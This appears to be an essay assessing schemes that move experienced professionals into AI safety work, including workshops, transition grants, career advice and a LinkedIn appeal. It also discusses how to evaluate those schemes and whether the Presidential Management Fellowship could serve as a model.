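Organisers can look for candidates by searching records such as competition results and past jobs. This helps because few successful professionals will come across AI safety by chance, let alone give up a career for it. The records also give organisers some evidence of ability before anyone applies.

The event introduces people to the field without requiring them to resign. To join a fellowship, an established professional has to leave a job and take a large pay cut for about three months, with no guarantee of work afterwards. A weekend is a much smaller sacrifice, and guests can meet people who already do the work. The proposal recommends covering several risks, because someone unmoved by a talk on alignment may be alarmed by one on smallpox.

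A grant then replaces some of the lost income and shows the person that somebody is willing to back them. Guidance helps people who don't know which jobs fit their experience or whom to ask. It could include introducing them to employers or matching a capable manager with a cofounder who knows the field.

None of these steps creates a vacancy at an existing organisation or helps employers assess CVs from unfamiliar backgrounds, so a scheme could produce many keen, well-funded candidates who still can't get hired.

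### Praxis and Lateral Workshop

Two events in 2026 tested parts of this plan. Both originated in the Generator Residency, a three-month programme in Berkeley run by Kairos and Constellation.

For Praxis, Chanden Climaco and Saul Munn looked through debating results and invited the most successful competitors. There was no application form. *What 27 AI safety generalists are building this summer*, written before the event, gives an expected attendance of 40, including 20 national champions. The guests received some reading and then spent two days in August with speakers from the field. The organisers have since been helping interested guests with applications, but they don't seem to have published how many there are.

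One commenter on the proposal was wary of recruiting many debaters because they might argue very persuasively for the wrong strategy. The commenter also thought the main benefit might be spreading ideas about AI risk among debaters, which a count of hires would not measure. In MATS's mentor profile *Dewi Erwan (BlueDot Impact)*, BlueDot's chief executive suggests trying the approach with other groups, such as elite military units, maths olympiad winners and product managers at fast-growing start-ups.

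Lateral Workshop took open applications, but applicants needed a working knowledge of AI safety as well as a strong career. Seth Lifland and Jacob Brinton planned it for 11 to 13 September in Berkeley, with travel, meals and accommodation paid, and check-ins afterwards. More than 700 people applied, according to Brinton in *Lateral Workshop applications*, and the organisers added places but still turned away some top candidates for lack of room. No account of the event seems to be public, so it isn't clear how many people attended or what they did next.

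If both events publish results, Lateral's will probably look better. Its applicants already knew the field, and Brinton gave credit for sacrifices that showed commitment, such as taking time off work to study. Many of them might have found jobs anyway. The debaters had not applied for anything, so if even two or three of them change careers, that will be stronger evidence of Praxis's effect than Lateral's results would be of its own.

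### Grants for the move

BlueDot's *Career Transition Grants* pay $20,000 to $200,000 to people moving into AI safety or biosecurity. BlueDot has awarded $5.3 million in 84 grants, an average of about $63,000. It no longer limits the grants to people in its own network, so a guest at an event like Praxis could now apply.

Two of the grant's conditions could still be awkward for someone with an established career. Applicants have to show that they are already moving towards the field, although achievements in another profession can count. They also can't keep even a part-time job during the grant, so a cautious professional has to resign before knowing whether the move will work. Part-time schemes suit cautious professionals better. *Widening AI Safety's talent pipeline by meeting people where they are* (2025) describes TARA, a 14-week technical course for people who can't put their careers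 on hold, and LISA's *Saturday AI Safety Studio* offers mid-career professionals meetups and shared working sessions.

Coefficient Giving's *Career development and transition funding* is broader, and can pay for a degree, a professor's sabbatical or a consultant's three months of exploration. One of the four past recipients the funder describes, Alexandra Souly, left a software job at Microsoft, used her grant to take a master's degree and has now spent two years at the UK AI Security Institute. Another, Robi Rahman, moved from chemical engineering to a data science job at Epoch AI, where he worked from 2023 to 2025, and then to MIRI.

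These are lasting jobs, the outcome that matters most. But the funder chose the four cases, and none describes a long earlier career. A third recipient, Bryce Cai, had cofounded a biology start-up and now works on the biological risks of AI. He estimates that his move would have taken several months longer without the grant. If he is right, the grant added those months of work to the field, rather than his whole career.

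The same funder, then called Open Philanthropy, recommended $6.7 million for such grants between 2022 and 2024, according to its *Support for career development and transitions*. The earliest recipients have had about four years to find work, so a count of how many are now in the field would be very informative. BlueDot could also count its own grantees, since it requires a report at the end of each grant and may ask for a follow-up.

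### Advice and an open appeal

Successif gives free career advice to mid-career and senior professionals. Its *Insights for people transitioning into AI Global Catastrophic Risk Mitigation* draws on more than 400 sessions with over 200 people. It lists four people who received job offers: a school principal and a consultant as research managers, a digital designer as a project director, and an engineer in communications.

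The four are only examples, so the true share of the 200 could be much higher than 2%. Successif doesn't publish that share, or say how many people who accepted offers were still in the job a year later. One advisee talked to about 100 people before finding a suitable role. Another volunteered for four organisations and was then invited onto an advisory board, which is a contribution but not necessarily a paid job.

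The organiser of the May 2026 LinkedIn appeal kept better track of the early stages. The post appeared on screens about 118,000 times, and about 2,200 people opened the linked article. The 27 calls were bookings, and twelve days later only about 11 had taken place, partly because of cancellations and no-shows. The organiser had closed the booking calendar after the first day, so the 27 bookings don't measure total demand.

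*Learnings from a 'viral' Linkedin post* reports that many callers needed an introduction to AI safety, whereas the organiser had expected people who already worried about catastrophic risk and needed directions. Some had worked in "trust and safety", which deals with abusive content on online platforms, and assumed that AI safety was much the same. Five callers seemed promising enough to stay in touch with. By July, at least five people had applied to BlueDot because of the post, a mid-career programme lead had won a place on a security residency, and an operations candidate had reached late-stage interviews for a job. Nobody had yet reported being hired.

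| Scheme | Interest | Participation | Job held a year later |
|---|---|---|---|
| Praxis | Invitation only | 40 expected | Too early |
| Lateral Workshop | Over 700 applications | Not reported | Too early |
| BlueDot grants | Not reported | 84 grants | Not reported |
| Coefficient Giving grants | Not reported | $6.7 million, 2022–2024 | Some chosen examples, no rate |
| Successif | Not reported | Over 200 people | Not reported |
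| LinkedIn appeal | 27 calls booked in a day | About 11 calls held in 12 days | Too early |

### What a fair trial would need

Even a complete last column wouldn't show what the schemes had achieved, because some of the people would have moved without them. *Do AI safety talent programmes work* audited 17 programmes, including BlueDot but none of the other schemes in the table, and found that none had published a comparison with rejected applicants or with anyone else.

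The audit recommends comparing applicants who scored just above the admission cut-off with those just below it. The two groups should be about equally able, so a large difference later would probably be due to the programme. The main outcome would be full-time work on AI safety 18 months after the decision, which researchers could often check from public profiles. Successif already rates applicants on a structured scorecard, according to its job advertisement *Application Scorer*. It would still need a lawful basis for using those records in research, and small programmes would have to pool their data.

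Praxis has no rejected applicants, so it would need a different design. The organisers could list 80 suitable debaters, invite 40 at random and follow up all 80. They should keep invited people who don't attend in the invited group, because those who do attend are probably already more curious about AI. Debaters also know one another, and guests who talk about the event with uninvited friends could make it look less effective than it was.

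One such weekend would probably be too small to show whether the invitation had an effect. Suppose four of the 40 invited people are in the field after 18 months, compared with one of the other 40. If all five would have moved regardless of invitation, chance alone would produce a result at least this favourable about 18% of the time. To have an 80% chance of detecting a difference between 10% and 2.5%, the organisers would need about 160 people in each group, or four events of Praxis's size.

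A defender of MATS objected to random selection, arguing that AI may match human abilities within a few years, so a fellowship shouldn't accept even slightly weaker people. This is a serious objection for a fellowship that can rank its applicants well. It matters less for Lateral, which had more top candidates than places and could have drawn lots among them.

Such a trial still wouldn't show whether the people who moved had only displaced equally good candidates. The audit found no programme that had published evidence on this. To find out, someone would have to ask employers how good their second-choice candidates were.

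### Does a hard route select for commitment?

Some people doubt that entry should become easier. A commenter on the proposal argued that obstacles filter out people who aren't committed, and that organisers should understand what a barrier does before removing it. The commenter conceded that family duties can stop even a very committed person.

One answer is that leaving a successful career is already a severe test, and a free weekend doesn't remove it. A stronger answer is that a hard route also selects for people with savings and no family duties. Both sides can be right, as a hypothetical example shows.

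Suppose 40 of 100 experienced candidates are strongly committed, and entry takes a year with almost no pay. Half of the committed candidates can afford that and persist, along with six of the other 60. The low pay raises the committed share from 40% to 77%, but it also excludes 20 committed candidates who needed an income. If grants allow 36 of the committed candidates and 18 of the others to continue, the committed share falls to 67%, while the number of committed candidates who remain rises from 20 to 36.

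The choice then depends on how much harm the 12 extra uncommitted people would do, so a stricter test makes most sense for jobs that involve strategy. Employers can also choose tests that cost less than a year's salary. Lateral gave credit for running a Saturday reading group. Many people with a mortgage could manage that, though it would be harder for a parent who works weekends.

### What people can learn in a weekend

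The proposal suggests that a week's reading and a weekend workshop could teach a professional a reasonable amount about AI safety. It advises organisers to leave out the field's internal disagreements, because motivated guests will look them up later. The commenter who defended obstacles agreed that a short event should mainly aim to spark interest, but doubted that people can learn to think from another point of view without help.

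Brinton's experience partly supports the commenter. Most of Lateral's unsuccessful applicants had not absorbed the field's priorities, even though the organisers had asked for working knowledge. Brinton thinks people learn these priorities gradually from many sources, but that this needn't take very long. A weekend is therefore more likely to be enough for someone who arrives prepared and carries on afterwards.

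BlueDot tried a more intensive format, *Context Week*, with 24 people from 31 August to 3 September 2026. Participants read original sources, debated assigned positions and wrote memos about their careers. Some already worked in the field. BlueDot's description of the week includes no results. A simple test would be to ask participants to explain a view they reject, before and after the week, and have people who hold that view mark the answers without knowing which came first.

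The plan's weakest part is that it leaves out the disagreements. Experts dispute whether some safety work makes AI more dangerous, and people should hear that before they give up a secure income.

### The Presidential Management Fellowship as a model

A participant in the interview study of experienced professionals suggested learning from a larger scheme, the former US Presidential Management Fellowship, which brought people with graduate degrees in any subject into the federal government. Applicants took one national assessment of their ability to write, analyse a problem, recommend a solution and communicate well, and every federal agency recognised a pass. Successful candidates then spent two paid years at an agency, which gave both sides time to find out whether they suited each other.

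The agencies all belonged to one government, but AI safety organisations have separate managers and funders and often disagree about what makes a good candidate. A shared pass would be useful only if several of them promised in advance to honour it, perhaps by letting holders skip the first round of hiring.

A test shared between organisations could save candidates a lot of time. If 30 people each apply to ten organisations, and each organisation sets a four-hour test, the candidates spend 1,200 hours on tests. One shared eight-hour test would take them 240. But a mistake in a shared test would shut a good candidate out of all ten organisations, so people would need a chance to retake it. A general test also suits recent graduates better than someone who has run a hospital's finances for twenty years, who needs an assessor who understands finance.

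Kairos is building a looser alternative called Talent Commons, a directory in which organisations share information about applicants who consent. Employers don't have to accept a common pass mark. But the directory draws on people who have already applied to something in the field, so it won't include professionals whom nobody has yet approached.

The two paid years would be easier to copy than the assessment. A funder could pay a newcomer's salary at an institute for a fixed term while the newcomer learned about the field at work. If the match was poor, the institute could let the term end instead of firing them, which should make it more willing to take on an outsider. At an assumed $100,000 a year, two years' salary would cost as much as BlueDot's largest grant, and the $5.3 million BlueDot has awarded would have supported 26 people instead of 84. A six-month placement would cost $50,000,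 less than BlueDot's average grant, though the institute would still have to find someone to supervise the newcomer.
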